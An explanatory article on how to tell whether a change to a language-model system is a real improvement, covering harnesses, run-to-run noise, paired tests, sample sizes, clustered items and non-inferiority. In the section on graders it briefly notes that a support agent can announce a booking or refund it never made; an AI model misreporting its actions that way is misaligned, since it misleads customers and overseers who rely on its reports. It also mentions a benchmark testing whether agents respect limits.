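# How to tell whether a change to a language-model system is an improvement

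## What it means to compare two versions of a language-model system

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Companies build chat assistants, customer-support agents and coding agents by adding written instructions and other software to such a model. The *system* is the model together with its prompt, tools, memory, settings and serving software. Teams change these systems often, and to decide whether to keep a change, they commonly run the version in use (the *baseline*) and the changed version (the *candidate*) on the same test questions and compare their scores. A higher score for the candidate may mean that the system has improved, but scores also depend on chance, on the choice of questions, on how the team arrived at the candidate, and on how long the test conversations run.

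### The parts of a system

The *harness*, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools and context and carries out its actions. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, splits a harness into three procedures, which determine what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the episode ends.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the cycle runs in a coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model replies with a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run a failing test. The harness runs the command in an isolated environment, adds the output to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final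 answer or the harness stops the cycle. When the history grows too long for the model to process at once, many harnesses cut or summarise it.

Settings and serving software are part of the system too. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test of 198 questions. The programs word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures (the setting for how randomly the model picks its next word) range from 0 to 1. These differences matter little for recent models on such a simple test. The company hosting the model mattered more. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers, and every model's score varied by provider, partly because some providers cut answers short. One provider never received the correct reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model works through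 a problem before it answers. All three effort levels therefore performed alike, and a team using that provider to test a change in effort would have unknowingly compared two identical systems.

### Kinds of change

A candidate can differ from its baseline in any of these parts. A team can switch to another model, or the provider can make the switch unasked. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) points out that providers silently switch which model a name refers to, so two tests of the same named model some months apart may involve different models. A team can also train the model further, or keep the model and change the prompt, the reasoning effort, the tools, or what the system keeps of earlier turns. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes changes to the reasoning effort, stored history and system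 prompt of its coding agent, all of which the company later reversed or repaired.

Such changes are frequent. The five open-source coding harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues followed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for two conventional developer tools. Updates can also install automatically.

Researchers disagree about how much changing the harness affects a score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model when the models are of similar strength. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, with one harness and 55.4% with another. Liu and Han (2026) object in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that almost all such figures come from single runs, so nobody can tell how much the score would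 have changed if the same harness had been run again. They ran seven models in three production harnesses, repeated runs with nothing changed, and found that no harness was consistently best. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one.

Liu and Han have the better controls, but all three of their harnesses are finished products, and a poorly designed one could still hurt performance. They also found large effects in particular pairings of model and harness. The harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model. Training can also make a model dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points under a different one. The effect of a new prompt or tool therefore depends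 on the rest of the system, and a change that helped one system needs testing again in the next.

### Items, runs and graders

An *item* is one test question or task together with the rule for scoring it. The *grader* applies that rule, and may be code, a person, or a second language model (a *model judge*). A *run* is one attempt by a system at the set of items. The *score* is usually the share of items that the system passes. Terminology varies in the literature. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a task and uses "evaluation harness" for the software that conducts the test, which is distinct from the harness inside the system.

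Anthropic's guide describes a test item in which a support agent handles a frustrated customer who wants a refund. Code checks that the ticket is marked resolved, the refund was processed, the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund within a limit, and the conversation took no more than ten turns. A model judge rates the agent's empathy and how clearly it explained itself. Checking the database matters because an agent can announce a booking or refund that it never made. Graders also sometimes mark down good work. On a flight-booking item, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the written policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer, but it was marked as having failed.

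A pass rate does not measure cost. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one coding harness on 50 tasks, using the same model throughout. They found no statistically significant rise in the share of tasks solved, but the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that providers bill for.

A difference in scores reflects the change only if the rest of the set-up stays the same, and readers can rarely check this from published scores. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began with two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks. After an afternoon with both reports, they still could not decide which to cite. They then graded eight papers on agent benchmarks for how fully each disclosed the benchmark version, harness, settings, cost and causes of failure. The papers averaged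 0.38 out of 1, as judged by a single auditor, and none disclosed what the model calls had cost. A team that runs both of its own versions is much better placed, because it can keep everything else the same except what its suppliers change.

### An invented example

Later sections return to this invented example. An online shop runs a support assistant, which is a language model with a system prompt and tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. The team writes a new system prompt and changes nothing else. It then runs the baseline and the candidate once each on the same 400 items. Each item is a single customer request with a rule for deciding whether the assistant handled it correctly. The baseline scores 70% (280 items passed) and the candidate scores 73% (292 items passed).

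### Four questions that the higher score leaves open

A candidate that scores higher on one run may not do so on another, because most systems choose their words partly at random. The same assistant can handle a request well one day and badly the next. This variation, called *prediction noise*, can change a score even when nobody has changed the system. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that single-run scores of unchanged coding agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A support assistant answering short requests may well vary less. Changes to training add another source of variation, because the same recipe started from a different random seed produces a somewhat different model, and the seed may be what caused the gain.

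The 400 requests are a sample of everything customers might ask, and another 400 might favour the old prompt. Variation in scores from one sample of requests to another is called *data noise*. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards institute released in February 2026, distinguishes two things a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader set of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the test. If the shop's team took all its items from old tickets about late parcels, adding more of them would not show how the new prompt handles a disputed charge.

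A rise from 70% to 73% deserves less trust if the team wrote forty new prompts and kept the best than if it wrote only one. Every measured score reflects both quality and luck, and the top scorer among many versions has probably had good luck that will not carry over to new items. Statisticians call this upward bias the *winner's curse*. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question of which candidate looked best during a search from the question of how the search's output will perform on fresh data, and the two have the same answer only if there was no search.

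In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. They kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a *selection set* (the items used to choose among versions), and also scored the results on 600 *held-out* items that played no part in the choice. When the selection set had only 16 items, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the held-out items. When it had 256, the excess was only 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang call this excess *inflation*. They use *overstatement* for the gain measured on the selection set minus the gain measured on held-out items, which equals the final version's inflation minus the starting version's.

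The comparison still doesn't show whether the candidate would stay ahead after many turns of conversation. Each of the shop's items ends once the assistant has dealt with one request, but real customers write back. By the thirtieth turn the model is working from a long history, much of which it wrote itself, and the harness may have cut or summarised parts of the conversation. An early mistake can affect later replies, and the new instructions may influence the model less than they did at the start. A change in behaviour as a conversation lengthens is called *drift*. One of the Claude Code faults appeared only in sessions that users resumed after more than an hour's pause, and none of Anthropic's tests caught it.

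Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. With a hundred runs on the same 400 items, the team would have very precise estimates of both scores on those items but would learn nothing about other requests or longer conversations.

### How often published work tests for chance

Most papers that introduce a benchmark do not test whether differences in their results could be due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially modified one. A language model narrowed 2,189 keyword matches to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then made the final selection and answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review also found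 that 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets.

The 16% is probably about right for academic work of that period. Reviewers who coded the same paper separately agreed only moderately across all questions (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), but whether a paper reports a statistical test is easier to judge than most of the other questions. The sample leaves out company releases that were not peer reviewed. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, reports that AI laboratories had begun putting error bars on their charts, but that these mostly showed one standard error and often weren't clearly labelled. The evaluation group METR was the only one he had seen using 95% confidence intervals. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated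 Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance whose comment period closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### The kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions.

| Kind of evidence | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| Statistical theory, including standard errors and item-by-item pairing | Another run; other items, if the test items are a fair sample of what users ask |
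| Reruns of an unchanged system, and repeated training with new seeds | Another run |
| Experiments that change the items, the wording or the grader | Other items |
| Scoring chosen versions again on held-out items | Whether the gain survives the picking |
| Simulated conversations and studies of long sessions | Many turns |
| Live experiments on real users | Parts of all four, for the users and the period covered |
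| Incident reports | Which faults got past the tests, and how |

Live experiments come closest to measuring what a team wants to know, because real users supply the requests and decide how long to keep talking. But they are slow, taking days or weeks given enough traffic, according to Anthropic. They also test only changes that a team has already released to users. Running many live experiments and keeping the best result reintroduces the winner's curse. Incident reports include details that averages leave out, but they don't show how common such faults are, because companies can only report the ones they have found.

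## Statistical theory for comparing two versions on the same items

Statistical theory is the easiest evidence to get about a change, because a team can apply it to results it already has. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the main formulas for evaluating language models. It treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The test score then estimates the score on that population, and the formulas give the typical size of the error in that estimate.

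### The standard error of one score

If a system passes a share p of n unrelated items, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, meaning its average squared distance from the mean. For the shop's baseline, p is 0.70 and n is 400, so the standard error is 2.3 points. The candidate's is 2.2 points. An estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so the baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from 65.5% to 74.5%. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

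### Data variance and prediction variance

Part of this error is data noise and part is prediction noise. Let x be the share of attempts at an item that the system would pass if it tried the item very many times. Then

total variance = Var(x) + average of x(1 − x)

Var(x), the data variance, is large when some items are much harder than others, because another 400 items would then contain a different mix of easy and hard ones. The average of x(1 − x), the prediction variance, is large when the system often passes an item on one attempt and fails it on the next.

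An assistant that passes the same 280 of 400 requests on every run has only data variance. An assistant that has a 70% chance of passing each request has only prediction variance. Both score about 70% with a standard error of 2.3 points, so the score from a single run isn't enough to tell them apart.

They need different remedies, though. Running every item K times and averaging the results gives

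variance of the score = ( Var(x) + average of x(1 − x) / K ) / n

Adding items shrinks both parts of the variance, but running each item more times shrinks only the prediction part. Extra runs would make the second assistant's score much more precise but wouldn't make the first's any more precise. In Miller's example, the items' true pass rates range evenly from 0 to 1, so the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Answering each item twice cuts the total variance by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

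Miller warns against counting repeated runs of the same items as independent results. If a team runs 400 items ten times and calculates the error as if it had 4,000 independent results, the error will be too small. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make answers repeatable, because this changes the system under test and can turn prediction variance into data variance. For example, suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce it.

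### Why pairing helps

If the shop had tested its two prompts on separate sets of 400 requests, the standard error of the gain would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 3.2 points. But it used the same requests for both, so a set with many hard requests would lower both scores, and much of that effect would cancel when the team subtracts one score from the other.

To use this, the team calculates a difference d for each item: +1 if only the candidate passed, −1 if only the baseline passed, and 0 if they had the same result. The gain is the average of d, and its standard error is √(Var(d)/n), where

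Var(d) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two versions tend to pass and fail the same items, and a larger covariance means a smaller error. The random parts of the two versions' answers are independent, so the covariance comes entirely from the items' true pass rates. Pairing therefore reduces data noise but not prediction noise.

Suppose that in the shop's test both prompts passed 258 items and both failed 86. The candidate alone passed 34, and the baseline alone passed 22. Then

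Var(d) = 56/400 − (12/400)² = 0.139

SE = √(0.139/400) = 1.9 points

Pairing narrows the 95% interval for the gain from [−3.3, +9.3] points to [−0.7, +6.7], which still includes zero. Getting an interval this narrow without pairing would have taken nearly three times as many items.

An exact test leads to the same conclusion. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the 56 differing items would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 22, in either direction, would then be about 0.14. This is the p-value of McNemar's test. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which here would have required a split of at least 36 to 20.

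Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of this test to detect whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged it. For two models that each pass about half the items and disagree on about 10% of them, they calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. Because only items on which the models differ affect the test, they also suggest leaving out items whose results rarely change. They ran one model ten times on a large multiple-choice benchmark and dropped the items whose result never varied. The shortened benchmark had a little over half the items, but it kept 86% and 89% of those on which two compressed versions differed from the original model. The pass rate on the remaining items is no longer meaningful as an overall score, so a team would use the shortened benchmark only to compare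 versions.

A one-sided test would halve the shop's p-value to about 0.07, but it is valid only if the team decided to test in one direction before seeing the results.

### How many items a comparison needs

The p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence for the new prompt, but it isn't evidence against it either, because the test was too small. To detect a true gain of δ with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a paired comparison needs about

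n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

Detecting a 3-point gain requires 7.85 × 0.139 / 0.03², or about 1,200 items. Without pairing, each version would need about 3,550. With only 400 items, the shop had roughly a 36% chance of a significant result if the new prompt really was 3 points better. The smallest gain it could detect with 80% power was about 5.2 points.

Repeated runs can replace some of the items. Suppose two-thirds of the 0.139 variance is prediction variance. Running each prompt ten times would then cut the standard error on 400 items from 1.9 to about 1.2 points, and about 485 items would be enough for 80% power. Compared with one run on 1,200 items, that takes about four times as many attempts but fewer than half as many items. This is often worthwhile for teams that write items by hand and can run them cheaply.

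Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000 items, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gain takes 969. He assumes that each version's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then halves the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/12, but he mistakenly uses 1/9. The corrected count is about 727. He also assumes no prediction noise. If each version instead gave one pass-or-fail answer per item, with the same spread of difficulty, detecting the same gain would take about 3,600 items. A minimum of 1,000 is therefore too low for many single-run comparisons, and a team does better to estimate Var(d) from its own earlier results.

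### Items that come in groups

All of these calculations treat the items as unrelated. Suppose the shop's team instead took 40 old support tickets and wrote ten items from each. If the new prompt suits one ticket, it will probably help on several of its ten items, so those ten provide less information than ten unrelated requests would.

Let v be the variance of d, m the number of items in a group, and ρ the correlation between the differences on two items in the same group. The variance of a group's total is mv + m(m − 1)ρv, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated items. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The standard error is multiplied by √1.9, or about 1.4, and rises from 1.9 points to 2.6. The 400 items give the same precision as about 210 unrelated ones, and detecting a 3-point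 gain would take about 2,300 items instead of 1,200.

Real groups can have much larger effects. Miller calculated ordinary standard errors and clustered ones, which allow for grouping, on the results of Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

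Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation within groups on two tests. It was typically about 0.03 on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software repository form a group, and about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school maths problems from templates. A single model's score on 100 GSM-Symbolic problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Ten rewordings of one support ticket probably behave more like maths problems from one template than like tasks from one repository, so the 0.1 in the shop's example may be too low.

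A test with very few groups contains too little information to correct for the correlation within groups. Qiu computed intervals by redrawing whole groups at random from the test and measuring how much the score varied. These intervals contained the true score 85% of the time when the groups were ten maths templates, but only 53% when they were two repositories. Estimating the correlation from earlier systems' results and widening the ordinary interval to match raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. Results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful for planning as results from ten. Qiu studied single scores, so a team comparing two versions would need to estimate the correlation of the differences d, which could be higher or lower.

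Grouping also affects McNemar's test, which assumes that pairs are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) uses the test to compare models with and without a program listing on 500 pairs of runs, five for each of 100 tasks. The paper acknowledges that these pairs are not independent, and therefore also counts how many tasks gained and how many lost.

### Noise across many pairs of models

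Miller's formulas don't show how large each kind of noise usually is. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this using millions of answers to individual questions. He compared every pair of models on each test, more than a hundred thousand pairs in all. For each pair he calculated the paired total noise, and where models had answered the same question several times, he split it into data noise and prediction noise. He plotted only pairs with fairly close scores, because larger differences are clear without statistics.

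On most tests, the total noise depended on little besides the pass rate, and a simple rule predicted it:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

The paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of either score, so a reader can judge the gap between published scores without seeing results for individual items. On 500 unrelated items with pass rates near 70%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a gap of less than 4 points could easily be chance. For the shop, this rule gives a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 1.9 from the actual results.

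Wang explains the rule by assuming that models nearly always pass or nearly always fail most items. If the pass rates follow a U-shaped Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, and the two models have the same pass rate on each item, the variance of d is exactly p(1 − p). The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models score near random guessing, and the noise is then closer to that of two unrelated sets of answers.

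Wang also found that paired prediction noise usually exceeds paired data noise. Items vary greatly in difficulty, but models of similar ability tend to struggle with the same ones, so pairing removes much of the data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. For two training runs that started from the same model, the data standard error on SWE-bench Verified was only about a sixth of the prediction standard error. Averaging results over five successive saved versions raised the gap between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

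Pairing and averaging therefore work well together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, for typical models that pass about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
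| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Once a team has paired its results, running the system more times is usually the next thing to try, but it may help little at a low temperature. On the coding test CRUXEval, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same. Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers and did not account for grouped items, which would add to the data noise.

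Averaging over a few runs leaves some prediction noise, which a team has to subtract to estimate the data noise. With five answers per problem on MATH500, the estimated data variance was off by about 70% without this correction.

A higher average also doesn't always mean a better product. In one of Wang's examples, model A is right 60% of the time on each question and model B 90%. If the product takes many answers and returns the most common one, both models approach 100% accuracy and B's advantage disappears. The shop's customers see a single reply, so the average pass rate is the right measure for them.

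### The dispute over small test sets

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of independent results gets closer to following a bell curve as the number of results grows. Wang treats the theorem as safe to use above roughly 100 items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, which include many expensive specialist tests.

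One study simulated tests with known pass rates. For each of 100 pass rates, it generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 items, and counted how often an interval contained the true rate. Nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate error by redrawing items at random from the test itself, also contained the true rate too rarely. Similar failures appeared when the study compared two models on the same items and when items came in groups.

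The formula fails most visibly when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If a system passes all 20 items in a test, p(1 − p) is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that standard software includes, runs from about 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every pass rate as equally likely. After S passes in n items, the pass rate then has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval always has at least its stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

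The main simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes before seeing any data. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the work with other distributions and found that the method's coverage was still generally at least as high as that of the standard intervals. However, the main simulations stop at 100 items, so they offer little direct evidence about tests with several hundred. Bowyer and colleagues say they deliberately avoided naming a fixed cut-off.

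For a single score on the shop's 400 items, the standard and Wilson intervals are nearly the same. For the baseline, the standard interval is 65.5% to 74.5% and the Wilson interval is 65.3% to 74.3%. A paired comparison, though, depends on how many items the two versions score differently. The shop had 56 such items, but two very similar prompts might differ on only five. Even if the candidate won all five, the exact p-value would be 0.06, so no result could be significant. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on what they may do, has only 45 paired scenarios and calculates the power of McNemar's exact test for each possible number of differing scenarios.

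Bowyer and colleagues are right that the safer methods take almost no extra effort, so there is little reason not to use them. But ignoring groups causes much larger errors than the ones they found at 100 items, where a 95% interval covered the true value 92.5% of the time. In Qiu's results, coverage was 51% when groups were ignored.

### Testing many metrics at once

The shop will probably look at more than the pass rate, perhaps also checking refund errors, tone, reply length, cost, and results for each type of request. If a new prompt changes nothing and the shop runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

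The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, m. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The result also depends on which tests are counted. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports Holm-adjusted p-values both for all 40 of its tests and for the 28 specified in writing before the main results were collected.

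These corrections cover several tests of one candidate. They don't remove the winner's curse that comes with picking the best of many versions.

When several benchmarks all measure quality, a team can combine them into one test. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to do this. Pooling all the items works best when a change causes a small drop everywhere, while testing the single largest drop works best when only one benchmark gets worse. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, falls between the two. Kübler and colleagues report a model as significantly worse if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05.

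They say that their method can confidently attribute drops as small as 0.3 points to real damage. Their example is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that stored some intermediate results at lower precision. It scored 0.3 points lower on about 20,000 items, with p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076 from the three tests. They acknowledge that counting a drop as real when any of the three tests is significant can produce a false-alarm rate of up to 15%, although the rate was lower in their simulations. With a Bonferroni correction for the three tests, this drop would not be significant. Their evidence for drops of 0.6 points or more is much stronger.

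If a team releases a change only when every metric passes its own safety test at the 5% level, a harmful change has at most a 5% chance of being released, however many metrics there are. This is because the change would have to pass the test on the metric it harms. But good changes fail more often under this rule.

### "No significant drop" and evidence of no drop

Many changes are meant to save money or time without lowering quality. Suppose the shop tries a cheaper model, which wins 26 items and loses 30. The score falls by 1 point, with a p-value of about 0.69. The 95% interval runs from −4.7 to +2.7 points, so quality could have fallen by more than 4 points, and the high p-value doesn't show that it is unchanged. A smaller test would be even less likely to find a significant drop.

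To show that a change does no serious harm, a team first chooses a margin, the largest loss it would accept. The test then reverses the usual hypotheses. In the formulation of *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), it assumes that the candidate is unacceptably worse unless the data refute this. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls the candidate *non-inferior* if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above minus the margin, and the two versions *equivalent* if the interval lies within the margin on both sides. With a 2-point margin, the shop's cheaper model does not qualify as non-inferior. The team has to set the margin before seeing the results, ideally basing it on something concrete such as a service agreement.

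*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) had no equivalence margin for one of its experiments, so where an interval included zero, it reported only that no effect was detected. A later experiment had a margin of 2 points, set in advance, which made it possible to test for equivalence.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims from papers, model descriptions and suppliers' documentation that a compressed model performed as well as the original. None came with such a numerical margin, set in advance. Singh argues that the published evidence can't establish the claims, not that they are false. He also collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models passed different items, and equal numbers of gains and losses had cancelled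 out.

This disagreement between versions determines how many items a team needs. At a margin of 2 points, assuming no true difference, Singh calculates that a team would need 749 items for the science test GPQA and 2,164 for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The number is higher for MMLU because compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 14% of its items, compared with about 5% on GPQA. The shop's versions also disagreed on 14%, so the shop would need about 2,164 items. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number.

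These counts are too low for the equivalence claims that Singh has in mind. They give 80% power to show that a candidate is not worse by more than the margin, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Equivalence also requires showing that the candidate is not better by more than the margin. The chance of passing both tests with these counts is about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes nearly 40% more items.

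A candidate can be non-inferior without being a proven improvement. The shop's new prompt had a 95% interval of −0.7 to +6.7 points, so if the team had chosen a 2-point margin beforehand, it could say that the prompt is at most 2 points worse. But if the items come in 40 groups with a within-group correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about −2.04 to +8.04, and the prompt narrowly fails the non-inferiority test. Some researchers use a 90% interval instead, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and with that interval the prompt passes.

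Published results can be just as sensitive to the choice of statistical method. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed coding models stay within 3 points of the highest-precision versions on 542 tasks. After Holm's correction, one statistical test gives p-values of 0.051 for two of the model sizes, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the paper reports that its conclusion about those sizes depends on the method.

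## Experiments that rerun an unchanged system

The formulas for comparing two versions need an estimate of prediction noise. A team can measure this noise directly by running one version many times and changing nothing. The true difference between any two of these runs is zero, so any difference in their scores is noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues reran unchanged coding agents on a large scale. They combined three open models with two harnesses and ran each combination at two temperatures, which made twelve configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model with further training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. One harness, nano-agent, was their own minimal design and had not been used to train any of the models. The other, R2E-Gym, was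 used for DeepSWE-preview's further training.

### How much identical runs differ

The 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier are the gaps between the best and worst of the ten runs in each configuration. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation across the ten runs, first at the temperature recommended for each model and then at zero.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
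|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The standard deviation is a better measure of variation between runs than the gap between the best and worst runs, which grows with the number of runs. The median standard deviation was about 1.5 points. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time, and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Many papers report gains of this size from one run of each version.

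The ordinary standard error already includes this noise. For an agent that solves 34% of 500 tasks, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 2.1 points, which covers both prediction noise and data noise. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, prediction noise makes up about half of the variance. A correct confidence interval from a single run therefore accounts for prediction noise, but a score reported without one does not.

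Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two attempts at the same task differed, and found it within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, its median position was the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at a temperature of zero.

Small differences in wording sometimes decided the result. In two attempts at a task from the web framework Django, Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens at a temperature of zero. In one attempt, it then proposed searching for a particular class, searched a single file and inserted its change in a place that broke the program's syntax. In the other, it proposed checking the Django source code, searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

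Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce noisier scores because early differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they didn't compare scores on short and long tasks. Attempts that end in the same result also diverge early, so early divergence alone doesn't show how often the result will change. Neither harness shortened or summarised the agent's history, a step that could add noise.

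### Why a temperature of zero does not make answers repeatable

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* pointed out in September 2025 that commercial services return different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero. At that setting, a model always picks the most probable token, so the answers should be identical.

Part of the reason is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 is rounded to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model calculates the probability of each token from a very large number of such sums.

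Rounding makes results differ between runs only if the order of the sums changes. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software splits up the sums. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that the main cause of these differences is that the batch size varies with the load on the server. The effect on each probability is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues a different text.

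Batch-invariant computation fixes this by doing the sums in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines released code for it and used it to get repeatable outputs from the open model Qwen3-8B, according to Willison. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs without the fix and identical outputs with it. The fix added about 34% in computing overhead, which probably varies with the model and hardware.

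A team that rents a model from a provider can't install this fix itself. It also doesn't cover anything outside the model, such as a web search that returns new results or a tool that times out. Making answers repeatable, like lowering the temperature, can turn prediction variance into data variance instead of removing it. Repeatability is more useful for finding bugs, because an engineer can reproduce a failure exactly.

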